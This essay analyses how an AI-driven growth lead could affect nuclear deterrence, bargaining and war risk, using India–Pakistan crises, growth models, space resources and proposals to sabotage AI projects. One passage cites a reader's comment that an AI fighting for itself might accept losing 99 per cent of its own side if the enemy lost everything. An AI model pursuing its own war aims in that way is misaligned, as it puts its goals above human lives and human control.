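Before any recognition of Taiwan's independence, the United States would be defending the status quo, and China would have to start a war to change it. Recognition would reverse these roles. China would then gain the bargaining advantage that Jervis attributes to the defender of the status quo, just when it had the most to lose. A growth lead could therefore make Taiwan much harder to invade, but declaring independence could still be dangerous.

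The military build-up would be expensive even for a leader. Fearon notes that Chinese missiles already endanger American forces in the western Pacific, so the United States would have to pay for conventional superiority there. *The U.S.-China Stability-Instability Paradox* (Hiim and Tunsjø, 2025) concludes that a limited conventional war is more likely in the seas around East Asia than a land war ever was in Cold War Europe, and that the fighting might turn into a limited nuclear war. According to *Another Long Peace?* (The National Interest, 2018), war is more likely in East Asia because any war in Europe carried an extreme risk of becoming all-out war, whereas a war in East Asia probably would not. The American and Chinese governments might therefore consider such a war worth risking.

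In *Memorandum on Reducing the Risk of U.S.-China Conflict in Maritime East Asia*, Kardon (2025) urges Washington to be more disciplined about which concrete interests in the region justify risking catastrophic war. A growth lead would make that discipline harder, because when ships and drones are cheap, a government can easily take on commitments before deciding whether they are worth a nuclear risk.

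If China had the growth lead instead, Taiwan would be in much more danger. China could try to take the island with conventional forces, and the United States would have to threaten nuclear war over territory that is not its own.

### Who gains from the paradox

Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, noticed that scholars who blamed the stability-instability paradox for violence in South Asia were describing two incompatible mechanisms, which favour different sides. Some thought the danger of nuclear escalation encouraged small attacks, while others thought the absence of that danger did.

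If small wars almost never go nuclear, conventional military strength decides them, which should favor the richer side. During the Cold War, the United States feared that conventional strength would decide a war in Europe. NATO planners believed the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces, and they doubted Moscow would expect the United States to accept its own destruction for France or Germany. The United States responded by deliberately making escalation more likely. It stationed troops in Europe partly as a tripwire, and put nuclear weapons where an invading army would either overrun them or provoke their use.

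A poorer state gains when there is a real possibility that a conflict will escalate to nuclear war. It can make a limited attack that is unlikely to start a nuclear war straight away, and rely on the stronger side's fear that a full-scale reply would start one. The danger also attracts foreign mediators, who might arrange a better settlement than the poorer state could get alone. But the risk has to be moderate. If every skirmish were likely to end in a nuclear exchange, starting a skirmish would be too dangerous for any state.

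### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan offer the closest thing to a test. Kapur cites figures from the early 2000s that put India's economy at $505 billion and Pakistan's at $68 billion, with India spending more than five times as much on defence. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The next year Pakistani soldiers, whom their government described as independent fighters, crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir. Near Kargil, they took a strip of land 8 to 12 kilometres deep along a 150-kilometre front. More than 1,000 people died in the fighting that followed.

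India fought to expel them but did not cross the line or attack elsewhere in Pakistan. Kapur takes this as evidence for the poorer side's advantage, arguing that Pakistan could attack because India feared a full-scale war might turn nuclear. Pakistan's arsenal made the attempt safer, but Pakistan eventually withdrew and kept none of the land. The nuclear explanation is also disputed. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, recalls a debate between Kapur and the political scientist Šumit Ganguly over whether the 1998 tests prompted the Kargil war or whether it happened despite them.

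India would also have needed time to turn its wealth into a military advantage. By Kapur's figures, India would have had about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks of mobilisation, and about 28 after six weeks. A decisive victory would have taken months. Some of India's restraint may therefore have come from the difficulty of winning a conventional war quickly. A country with an AI-driven growth lead might not face the same delay if its factories could replace equipment in days.

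India became less restrained over the following decades. In February 2019, after an attack at Pulwama in Kashmir killed 40 Indian paramilitary troops, India bombed a target inside Pakistan, the first time a nuclear state had used air power on another's territory. Pakistan responded with its own air raid and shot down an Indian jet, and the crisis ended within days.

The crisis of May 2025 went much further. *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025), by the political scientist Christopher Clary, reconstructs it from evidence that both governments had distorted. On 22 April gunmen killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, and India blamed Pakistan. The next day India suspended the treaty that divides the waters of the Indus river system, and Pakistan said it would treat any diversion of water as an act of war. On 7 May India struck nine sites that it linked to militants, two of them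 deep in Pakistani Punjab, where it had not attacked since 1971.

India deliberately avoided attacking Pakistan's military that night. This restraint may have led to losses, because Pakistan's air defences were intact and probably brought down several Indian aircraft, perhaps as many as four. The two sides then exchanged drones for two nights. On the night of 9 May Pakistan stepped up its attacks, and India hit at least eleven military sites, including the Nur Khan airbase, which is in the same military district as the headquarters for Pakistan's nuclear planning. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls nuclear use, but about three hours later the defence minister said that no meeting had been scheduled. Fewer than 200 people had died by the time the two sides agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon, with American help.

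Since Kargil, India, the richer side, has found more that it can do below the nuclear threshold. Better missiles and drones let it hit targets across Pakistan without sending pilots or troops over the border. *Why the Next India-Pakistan War Will Escalate* (2026) describes the result as a significant expansion of conventional conflict below the nuclear threshold. AI would presumably extend this trend by making weapons more precise, which lets a stronger country inflict harm in smaller and more controllable amounts. However, India's gains were modest for a state with such an economic advantage. It took no territory and did not change Pakistan's government, and Clary expects more crises, probably worse ones.

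Pakistan also fought with Chinese fighters, air-to-air missiles and air defences, so it did not have to rely on its own economy. At least one American official credited the Chinese J-10 with bringing down Indian aircraft. A country that has fallen behind may be far harder to coerce than its own output suggests if a rich country supports it. If Russia fell behind, for example, its ability to resist pressure would depend a good deal on what China was willing to sell it.

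Explanations differ on why the fighting stopped. The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) suggests that Indian air superiority and accurate missiles may have dissuaded Pakistan from using its short-range nuclear weapons. A simpler explanation is that India never came close to threatening Pakistan's survival. BASIC's *Unpacking the May 2025 India–Pakistan Crisis* (2026) emphasises each side's confidence that the other won't force it to choose between humiliation and nuclear use. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, examine five crises that ended with American mediation. If mediation was essential, these crises offer less reassurance about a contest between the United States and China, because no outside power would have comparable influence over both.

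Kargil, 2019 and 2025 all involve the same two states and the same dispute, and statistical tests of the paradox on larger samples also have problems. A sevenfold economic lead built over decades may also be a poor guide to a lead that doubles every few years.

### One demand too many

The leader could try to get through small demands what it couldn't get by demanding everything at once. In Fearon's auction, this doesn't help if the laggard's stake divides as evenly as the leader's goal. In the earlier example, each side would lose 1,000 units in a nuclear war, the leader valued its goal at 50 and the laggard valued preventing it at 400, so the leader backed down first. Suppose the leader splits the goal into ten demands worth 5 each, and each demand threatens 40 units of the laggard's stake. The leader can accept a risk of war of about 0.5 per cent over one demand and the laggard nearly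 4 per cent, so the leader still backs down every time.

Small demands help the leader only if the laggard treats the early ones as minor. If the laggard expects to lose only 2 units by conceding the first, it will accept a risk of just 0.2 per cent to resist, and the leader gets what it demanded. A laggard that foresaw the whole series should resist the first demand much more strongly, because each concession could leave it poorer or weaker when the next demand came. But it would then have to threaten nuclear war over something that its public, and perhaps its generals, considered trivial. A patient leader could therefore disempower the laggard gradually, through demands that each seemed too small to justify a war.

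The obvious objection is that nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke nuclear escalation. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concedes that the decision to escalate can depend on fears for the regime, domestic politics and personal honour. A government might tolerate a lot of pressure and then react violently to a minor insult. If thirty demands each carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear war, the leading country would have only about a 55 per cent chance of avoiding war across all thirty.

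AI might reduce that uncertainty by simulating the rival's decisions. In the same RAND volume as Fearon's chapter, Sarah Kreps argues that very capable AI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings between states. In the example, the leader's chance of avoiding war would rise to 74 per cent if AI cut the risk per demand to 1 per cent, and to 97 per cent if AI cut the risk to 0.1 per cent.

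The predictions are hard to test. Fearon's limit on exact forecasts of complex events also applies to whether a particular war would go nuclear. Forecasters can estimate the probability, but they have almost no real data to check their estimates against. To be 95 per cent confident that a type of demand carried less than a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war, a forecaster would need a record of about 3,000 such demands without one. Yusuf and Zeb count only six militarised crises between India and Pakistan.

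Warnings may also fail to change anyone's behaviour. According to Clary's account for the Stimson Center, American officials saw alarming intelligence on 9 May 2025, whose content is still not public. Vice President Vance phoned Prime Minister Modi to warn of a high probability of dramatic escalation. The heaviest strikes of the conflict came a few hours later.

The laggard, meanwhile, could use AI to make its intentions harder to judge. The Modern War Institute article predicts that AI will produce fake satellite imagery and convincing imitations of people in the nuclear chain of command, and will make escalation less predictable. That would protect the laggard from a rival trying to find out exactly how much pressure it will tolerate, but the rival would also be more likely to exceed that limit by mistake.

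The leader might instead try to move the limit by persuading the laggard's government that each concession was tolerable. According to the LessWrong essay, superhuman persuasion is likely to work very well on leaders who face it unaided but much less well on leaders with their own AI advisers, because they would trust those advisers more and the advisers would have the advantage of arguing for the truth. China could build such advisers itself. Russia might have to get them from China or the United States, and would then have to decide whether to trust them.

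## Growth models and what deterrence does not protect

The country leading in AI may grow without wanting anything from its rival. Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought describes how a country could peacefully come to produce almost all of the world's output. The essay leaves out military intervention, so we need other sources to assess what role nuclear weapons might play.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

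In recent history, economies have doubled roughly every thirty years. If two countries grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern once machines do physical as well as mental work and countries can reinvest their output in more machine labour. Larger economies would then grow faster than smaller ones.

In the simplest version, each country's growth rate is proportional to its own output. Output then follows the equation

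$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where *Y*₀ is starting output, *t* is the number of years and *k* sets how strongly size feeds growth. The table applies it to two countries that share neither trade nor technology, with starting outputs of 60 and 40 and *k* = 0.0005.

| Year | Leader's output | Laggard's output | Leader's share | Leader's growth rate | Laggard's growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
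| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 3% | 2% |
| 15 | 109 | 57 | 66% | 5% | 3% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% | 300% | 6% |

Both countries follow the same curve, with the laggard always about 17 years behind. The laggard produces a third less than the leader at the start and 98 per cent less by year 33. A few months later the equation gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so physical limits must take over at some point. For the argument to hold, the equation only has to be roughly right for long enough. Davidson thinks output would have to double every couple of years for one country to pull away from everyone else, and finds it plausible that mature technology could double it in weeks.

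Trade weakens the argument considerably. If the two countries traded so freely that growth depended on their combined output, the ratio between them would stay at 60 to 40, and both would be much richer. By year 15 the leader would have 240 instead of 109, and the laggard 160 instead of 57. A leader that wants to outgrow its rival must therefore give up a lot of wealth. It must also start with more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

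The United States produces about a quarter of world output. Davidson suggests that AI could raise this to around 70 per cent if it did for America what the industrial revolution did for Britain, and notes that the United States and its allies already produce more than half. Even then, no country makes everything it needs. For instance, advanced chips depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A sudden end to trade might cut output everywhere to a third for a while, though Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one.

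The objection that worries Davidson most is that rivals would copy the leader's technology. They could take apart its robots, train their own models on the outputs of its models, or learn from what its companies publish. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States, so American companies might profit most by using their AI to direct German workers in German factories, which would leave the new robots in Germany. To prevent this, Washington would have to stop its own companies from making many profitable sales. Davidson thinks that would take unusually tight coordination, which might follow a coup by a small group or come from a bloc of allies that extended today's chip export controls against authoritarian countries. With such an effort the leader could probably outgrow the world, but Davidson is "pretty unsure" whether copying would stop an American-led bloc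 from passing 90 per cent.

How much a lagging country gains from copying depends on how good its own AI is. If the leader's research ran at a hundred times today's speed and the laggard's engineers took two years to reproduce a machine, the leader would meanwhile have done the equivalent of two hundred years of research at today's speed. A laggard with AI nearly as good as the leader's could copy almost as fast as the leader invented. China would plausibly have AI that good, but Russia would not unless someone supplied it.

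These conditions also make the process less peaceful than it sounds. A country could reach 60 or 70 per cent of world output by being good at AI and selling it. To go from there to 99 per cent, it would have to deliberately keep its rivals poor, in a way they would notice.

### Would growth accelerate that much?

Most economists doubt that AI will bring double-digit growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed 69 economists between October 2025 and February 2026, and their median forecast was American growth of 2.5 per cent a year. They gave a 14 per cent chance to a rapid scenario in which, by 2030, AI could run a business as well as a competent chief executive and robots could do nearly all industrial tasks faster than people. Even in that scenario, their median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 1 to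 7. They argued that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, that populations are ageing, and that double-digit growth has no precedent in a developed economy.

AI progress since the survey closed may have made the 14 per cent look low. It affects the 3.5 per cent less, because that forecast already assumes rapid progress. If the economists are right and only the leader gets the faster growth, its economy will grow by about a quarter relative to its rival's by 2050. A gap of that size is unlikely to make any nuclear deterrent fail.

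The best-developed reason for doubt comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, who model an economy as a set of tasks that are all essential. Take two tasks that each produce 100 units, with total output equal to

$$\frac{1}{1/100 + 1/100} = 50$$

If machines make the first task ten times as productive, total output rises only to 91. Even if they make it infinitely productive, total output rises only to 100, because the second task limits the total. Jones and Tonetti call tasks like the second weak links. In their model, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead starts to behave like the computer industry, output becomes infinite, but not until about 2060.

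*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports a still lower estimate, from the economist Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent in total over ten years. The paper also proposes that the last weak link will be people checking what AI systems have done, which could hold back growth even if machines did 99 per cent of the work.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models two feedback loops. Better technology in one field speeds up research in others, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5 per cent of work in other sectors makes output infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads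 through the remaining tasks quickly enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result in a model where production generates data, data allows more automation, and the extra output pays for more machines.

Jones and Tonetti also get explosive growth once machines have taken over the last essential tasks, so the two camps mainly disagree about when that will happen. We can infer little about machines that do research themselves from seventy years of American data, or about how long it takes to build a copper mine from a six-year simulation. A leader growing at 30 per cent a year seems possible enough to plan for, though it would be a mistake to treat it as the default.

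### What a nuclear threat can protect

A nuclear threat is most believable when a state is defending what it already holds. On 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy gave the examples of territorial integrity and the survival of the regime, and a rival's growth at home takes away neither. In the example with starting outputs of 60 and 40, the laggard's share of total output falls from 40 per cent to 2 over the 33 years, but its own output nearly triples and it keeps all its land and its government.

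To stop the leader's growth by nuclear threat, the laggard would have to tell the leader to stop building factories or face war. Carrying out the threat would end the most prosperous period in the laggard's history and lead to the destruction of its cities. The laggard would also struggle to say when it would act, because no single factory makes a rival too large, whereas an invasion begins when troops cross a border. The leader would be defending its own territory and livelihood, so it would have the defender's usual bargaining advantage.

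This reasoning may be too optimistic, because avoiding falling permanently behind could itself become a vital interest. The laggard may fear the factories less than what they will build in ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how a state that expected its rival to develop effective missile defences might feel pressure to strike first, before it lost the upper hand. A government might also expect to collapse from within. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that the United States never defeated the Soviet Union militarily, but its richer economy sustained an arms race whose cost contributed to the Soviet collapse. A Russian government could easily see itself in the same position. Still, Soviet leaders watched their country decline for years without using nuclear weapons to stop it.

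In Fearon's auction, the side willing to run the greater risk of war gets its way. This helps show how much the laggard would have to fear falling behind before it could stop the leader's growth. As before, a nuclear war costs each side 1,000 units and the laggard's government values its survival at 400. If the government sees a one in twenty chance that falling behind will eventually destroy it, it has 20 units at stake and will accept a risk of war of about 2 per cent to stop the leader's growth. If it sees an even chance, it has 200 units at stake and will accept a risk of about 17 per cent. But if the leader values its future growth at 300 units, it will accept a risk of about 23 per cent. The laggard will accept a higher risk than that only if its government believes there is more than a 75 per cent chance that falling behind will destroy it.

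A demand to halt growth altogether is therefore about the worst use the laggard could make of its weapons. It would do better to demand something the leader values less, such as a limit on interceptors or a share of the gains. The leader can make itself look less threatening by spending its new wealth on housing and medicine instead of deploying submarine-hunting drones across the North Pacific. But the laggard knows that the same automated factories could switch from civilian goods to drones in months.

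### Resources that nobody owns

Some of the resources for growth lie outside any country's borders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that an early leader could build vast solar farms on the high seas, buy up mineral deposits before others saw their value, or file patents on an unprecedented scale. The largest gains would come from space, because Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. A country that captured even a small part of the rest would have an economy far larger than the entire world economy today.

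Davidson describes two ways in which taking resources in space could matter. The race for them could be winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60 per cent of world output ended up with more than 90 per cent of the solar system, though Davidson doesn't claim to know whether it would be. Even if every country took a share of space equal to its share of world output, the timing would matter. A country with 90 per cent of world output would normally lose its lead eventually, because it would run out of new technology to discover and the others would catch up. But if it had already taken 90 per cent of the solar system, catching up in technology would no longer close the gap.

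*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers Russia's expansion as a precedent. Russia increased its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly thanks to better weapons, and much of its power still rests on that land. Russia had to fight many of the people who lived there. Asteroids are uninhabited, so a country could mine them and come to dominate all the others without fighting anyone or making any other country poorer in absolute terms.

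The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main law on the subject, forbids states to appropriate outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It also forbids them to place nuclear weapons in orbit, so a laggard could not lawfully move its deterrent there. Project Ploughshares' *Freedom in outer space at risk* compares space under the treaty to international waters, which every country may use but none may claim.

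The freedom to use space mostly benefits whoever can use the most of it. The owner of a swarm of solar collectors could occupy the best orbits around the Sun while denying that it had appropriated anything, since it would have claimed no territory. The Outer Space Treaty also leaves unclear who owns the metal that a company mines from an asteroid. According to The Guardian, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have systems for licensing the extraction of space resources, while Russia and China defend space as common property. No global body has clear authority over this, and the major space powers largely ignored the 1979 Moon Agreement, an earlier attempt at a framework. The American space-policy scholar Scott Pace told GZERO Media that space already has quite a lot of law, and that clumsy additions could infringe the freedom to use it. A state can also leave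 the Outer Space Treaty on one year's notice.

Even so, a clearer rule might help a laggard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that other countries would be more likely to intervene against an exclusive grab, while they still could, if it plainly broke international law. Deterrence theory also supports setting a rule early, because it is easier to deter the leader from sending machines to an asteroid than to compel it to remove them once they are working there. The laggard would not need a nuclear threat. It could threaten to destroy a mining robot, which is far more believable than a threat to destroy Chicago because the robot has no crew. But the laggard would need its own space industry to carry out that threat.

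A leading country might try to stop a laggard from reaching space. Forethought's *Could Space Debris Block Access to Outer Space?* considers whether a country could leave Earth, then fill orbit with debris to trap everyone else. The method looks weak because rockets could carry better shielding without adding too much weight. Forethought leaves open whether better methods exist, and notes that militaries have probably studied the question because they want to shoot down nuclear missiles during launch. A country that could reliably stop its rival's rockets from leaving the atmosphere would have much of the capability needed to stop its missiles too. The laggard could reasonably treat a blockade of space as an attack on its deterrent, which would make its nuclear threat much more credible than a threat over asteroids alone.

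80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that countries may find it easiest to agree on questions that aren't urgent yet, such as settlement beyond the solar system. By that logic, the best time to agree on who gets what inside the solar system is before any country has a growth lead, when no government can be sure whether it will be the one ahead.

### What retaliation could still destroy

In the cases so far, the laggard makes threats over growth. Growth also affects how much the leader would suffer if the laggard retaliated against an attack, increasing the harm in some ways and reducing it in others.

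As the leader gets richer, it has less to gain from conquering the laggard and more to lose. At the start of the 60-and-40 example, seizing the laggard's entire economy undamaged would increase the leader's output by two thirds. In year 33 it would add only 2 per cent, which the leader would gain through its own growth in under two and a half days. The leader might still want to attack for security or ideology, but not for economic gain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that people become more cautious as they get richer. They pay more to extend their lives, and they care more about avoiding catastrophic losses than about making equally large percentage gains.

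An advanced economy may also be easier to cripple. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that when output depends on weak links, damage to one can greatly reduce it. With two essential tasks that each produce 1,000 units, the earlier formula gives total output of 500. If retaliation destroys nine tenths of one task and leaves the other untouched, total output falls to 91, so a 45 per cent loss of capacity cuts output by 82 per cent. A handful of surviving warheads could do this much damage to a leading country that made all its chips in a few very large plants.

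But a rich country can build more plants, spread them out and recover faster. A country growing at 3 per cent a year that lost nine tenths of its industry would need about 78 years to replace it. If its factories and robots could double every year, it would need a little over three years, provided that the surviving tenth included every essential part of the supply chain. Davidson expects roughly that rate of doubling soon after AGI. Industry in space would be safer, since today's nuclear missiles can't reach an asteroid. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* pointed out that AI systems destroyed in a war could be restored from backups. An AI fighting for itself might accept the loss of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything.

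The next table separates the leader's losses into people, who cannot be restored from backups, and exposed industry. It applies Tan's threshold formula to a first strike with a 90 per cent chance of disarming the laggard. All the values are invented.

| Leader's situation | People at risk | Industry at risk | Total damage | Gain needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the growth lead | 800 | 200 | 1,000 | 122 |
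| Ten times the industry, all exposed | 800 | 2,000 | 2,800 | 322 |
| Ten times the industry, 95% of it dispersed or in space | 800 | 100 | 900 | 111 |
| The same, with citizens valued twice as highly | 1,600 | 100 | 1,700 | 200 |
| The same, with citizens valued half as highly | 400 | 100 | 500 | 67 |

Dispersing industry removes all the extra caution that comes from owning more of it, but leaves the threshold only slightly below its original level, because most of the original damage was to people. The strength of the laggard's deterrent then depends on how much the leader's government cares about its people. If greater wealth makes the government more protective of them, the deterrent gets stronger even though the leader's factories are safe.

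In reply to the comment about backups, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a state which values its civilians is much easier to threaten than an AI that values only the long-term outcome. A democratic United States would not attack China with new weapons unless it was almost certain of escaping a catastrophic response. But the paper also warns that automation removes governments' long-standing need for people to work and fight. Rulers with safe bunkers, automated industry and a loyal robot army might therefore value their citizens' lives less, as in the table's last row. The author is less worried that such rulers would launch a first strike than that they would take more risks in smaller disputes, for example by demanding a larger part of the Moon.

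A leader that did value its citizens could try to protect them by building shelters or moving them out of the cities. Either would take years for hundreds of millions of people, and the laggard would see it happening and have time to add warheads. In the 60-and-40 example, the laggard ends up with nearly three times the output that paid for its original arsenal. The leader becomes fifty times as rich as the laggard, but this does not make its cities any harder to destroy.

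## Bargaining theory and a lagging state's claim to a share

Even if the lagging state cannot use nuclear threats to stop the leader's growth, it might use them to claim a share of the gains. Political scientists usually study such claims with a bargaining model from James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). The model starts from the fact that wars destroy things both sides would like to keep. Two governments that know this should prefer some peaceful division of whatever they are disputing to a fight over it.

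In Fearon's example, two sides are dividing $100. They can fight instead of agreeing, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Suppose the leader produces 900 units a year and the laggard 100, and the total of 1,000 is in dispute. In a conventional war that cost each side 50, a leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning could expect to end up with 850 and the laggard with 50. Both would therefore prefer any split that gave the laggard between 50 and 150 to war. If war would ruin both countries completely, almost any split is better than fighting. Nuclear weapons raise the most that the laggard could get, but they also lower the least it might accept, and the model doesn't determine where in between the bargain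 will fall. The existing split of 900 to 100 is one of the possible bargains, so the laggard needs some way to get the leader to accept a different one.

Fearon finds two main reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach a deal. They may have private information and a motive to lie about it, or they may be unable to trust each other's promises.

The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows how private information can prevent a deal. Russia refused repeated Japanese offers over Korea and Manchuria because the tsar's government thought Japan was too weak to attack. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved, but it had no good way to convince Russia. The Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the battle plan would have spoiled it. A leading state that had learned to track the lagging state's submarines would be in Japan's position, because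 proving that it could do so would show the lagging state what to fix. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies the same model to a conflict between people and AI systems, and points out that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can jump suddenly. Both problems would also make it harder for governments to judge each other's AI.

Some prizes may be impossible to divide, but Fearon doubts that this explains many wars, because governments can often pay for what they might otherwise fight over. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. A share of economic output is even easier to divide than land.

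### What removing a small risk is worth

Suppose the laggard can create a one-off 1 per cent risk of a war that would permanently ruin both countries, perhaps by putting its missiles on a hair trigger. The leader's expected loss is 9 units of output a year and the laggard's is 1. The leader would gain by paying up to 9 units a year to remove the risk. That payment would equal nearly a tenth of the laggard's output but only a hundredth of the leader's. Being poorer helps the laggard because it has less to lose from the same risk.

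Output is a poor measure of what a country would lose in a nuclear war, though. If each government also values its people's survival at 500 units a year, the risk is an expected loss of 14 units for the leader and 6 for the laggard. The leader would give up more to remove the risk than if only output counted, but the laggard's own expected loss from carrying out the threat would be six times as large.

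If the leader refuses to pay, the laggard would lose 1 a year by running the risk and would gain nothing. A leader that expects the laggard to realise this can ignore the demand.

Schelling, who coined the word *compellence* in *Arms and Influence* (1966), explained why demands like this are harder to enforce than deterrent threats. To deter an attack, a state can set up its threat and wait, but to compel, it usually has to act first, set a deadline and make clear what would satisfy it. Nothing happens if a deterrent threat works, whereas the target of a compellent threat has to be seen giving way. A laggard that has only failed to get a payment also still has its cities, its government and its 100 units of output to lose.

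The laggard could create the risk before making its demand. Suppose it puts its forces on alert, creating a 1 per cent risk of ruin each month, and offers to stand down for 5 units a year. Looking one month ahead, it should hold out if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that the leader will pay. The leader should pay if it thinks the laggard is more than about 56 per cent likely to hold out for another month, because another month of risk means an expected loss of 9 units. Both governments then have good reason to look more stubborn than they are, and a war could start while each waits for the other to give in.

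The leader might also have a cheaper way to remove the risk. If interceptors costing 4 a year could do so, the leader would have no reason to pay the laggard 5.

### Paying more than once

A government that pays once may soon face another demand. North Korea, for example, has won fuel and food aid in talks over its weapons programme without giving up its weapons. If the leader agrees to pay 5 a year and the laggard then demands another 5, the total of 10 is more than the 9 the leader would have lost by refusing and facing the risk once. A leader that expects demands to keep rising should therefore refuse the first one, even though it looks like a good deal on its own.

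Fearon notes that a small state may fight a losing war to show that it is hard to subdue, as Finland did against the Soviet Union. A laggard might also run a risk after the leader refuses one demand, so that the leader takes the next one seriously. In the example, this costs the laggard 1 a year, which is worthwhile if it adds more than 20 percentage points to its chance of later winning 5 a year. Repeated bargaining therefore makes the laggard's threat more believable, but it also gives the leader more reason to resist.

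As the leader grows, a fixed concession takes up a smaller share of its output. If the leader grows at 30 per cent a year, its output rises from 900 to about 12,400 after a decade, and a payment of 5 falls from 0.56 per cent of its output to 0.04 per cent. A laggard growing at 3 per cent a year would go from 100 to about 134. A new 1 per cent risk of ruin would then reduce the leader's expected output by 124 a year, almost as much as the laggard's whole economy. The leader could therefore transform the laggard's economy with a payment that is a small share of its own output.

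A lagging state could also raise its demands as the leader grew, in which case the concession would not shrink as a share of the leader's output. And some governments would refuse almost any demand from a nuclear blackmailer, because their voters would punish them for giving in.

### A promise the leader may not keep

The leader could promise to share its future gains, but by the time it has them it will be stronger and could break its promise. Fearon calls this a commitment problem and argues that it is the real cause of preventive war between rational states.

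Suppose two states dispute an income of 100 a year, and each values next year's income at 90 per cent of this year's. The whole future stream is worth 1,000. The rising state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today, but will have a 90 per cent chance from next year onwards. War would cost the declining state 50. By fighting now, it can expect 450 (half of 1,000, less 50). If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most the full 100 this year. From next year the rising state will leave it only 5 a year, just enough to make war not worth fighting. Those later payments are worth 45 today, so waiting brings at most 145 and the declining state attacks.

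The rising state would have liked to promise more than 5 a year, but once it was stronger it would have had no reason to keep the promise. In Fearon's model, the declining state attacks whenever

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c(1-\delta)^2$$

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the value of next year's income relative to this year's, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war, measured in years of the disputed income. The condition applies when war is cheap enough that the declining state could still threaten to fight later. In the example, the left side is 0.31 and the right side 0.005.

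Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it never expects its rival to attack. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and destabilise Austria-Hungary. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but was not enough to cause one by itself.

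A secure second strike removes most of this motive, because growth cannot help the leader win a war that would ruin both sides. The motive returns if the lagging state expects growth to let the leader disarm it. In his later chapter on AI, Fearon doubts that growth could do this against a well-protected force, which is consistent with the 1995 model.

When the laggard should bargain also depends on whether its deterrent will keep working. A 1 per cent risk of ruin costs the leader 9 a year today and 124 a year in a decade's time, so a laggard that trusts its submarines may get better terms by waiting. Its leverage would fall below today's level only if the leader's defences cut the expected damage by more than about 93 per cent. A laggard that expects this has to use its leverage early. If it also doubts that any agreement will last, it may be tempted to attack early.

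### Threatening AI projects instead of cities

Early on, the laggard can also target the AI projects that the leader's growth depends on, which saboteurs might be able to disable. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If any state makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone, its rivals sabotage the project before it can succeed. They would start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks if that failed, and bomb data centres only as a last resort.

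A threat of sabotage avoids the weakness in the laggard's demand for payment, which is that starting a nuclear war after a refusal gains the laggard nothing. Disabling a data centre at least delays what the laggard fears. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that sabotage can therefore deter without any later retaliation, even if the victim can't tell who was responsible. They think it would work today because the largest data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. They suggest that sabotage should begin when AI systems start doing AI research with no human involvement.

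Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, estimates how likely such threats are to hold back an American lead. Delaney thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that Beijing would expect to lose almost all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. If so, Delaney estimates about a 60 per cent chance that Chinese sabotage would set American AI back by half a year or more. Given both of these, Delaney estimates a 60 per cent chance that Washington would give way instead of escalating. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three hold.

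These estimates are one researcher's judgements, and small changes in them change the result a lot. Raising each by ten percentage points gives 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten gives 15 per cent. Delaney thinks China would be reluctant to rely on American promises, but might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by stealing American models. If American companies added computing power gradually, China might never find an obvious moment to act.

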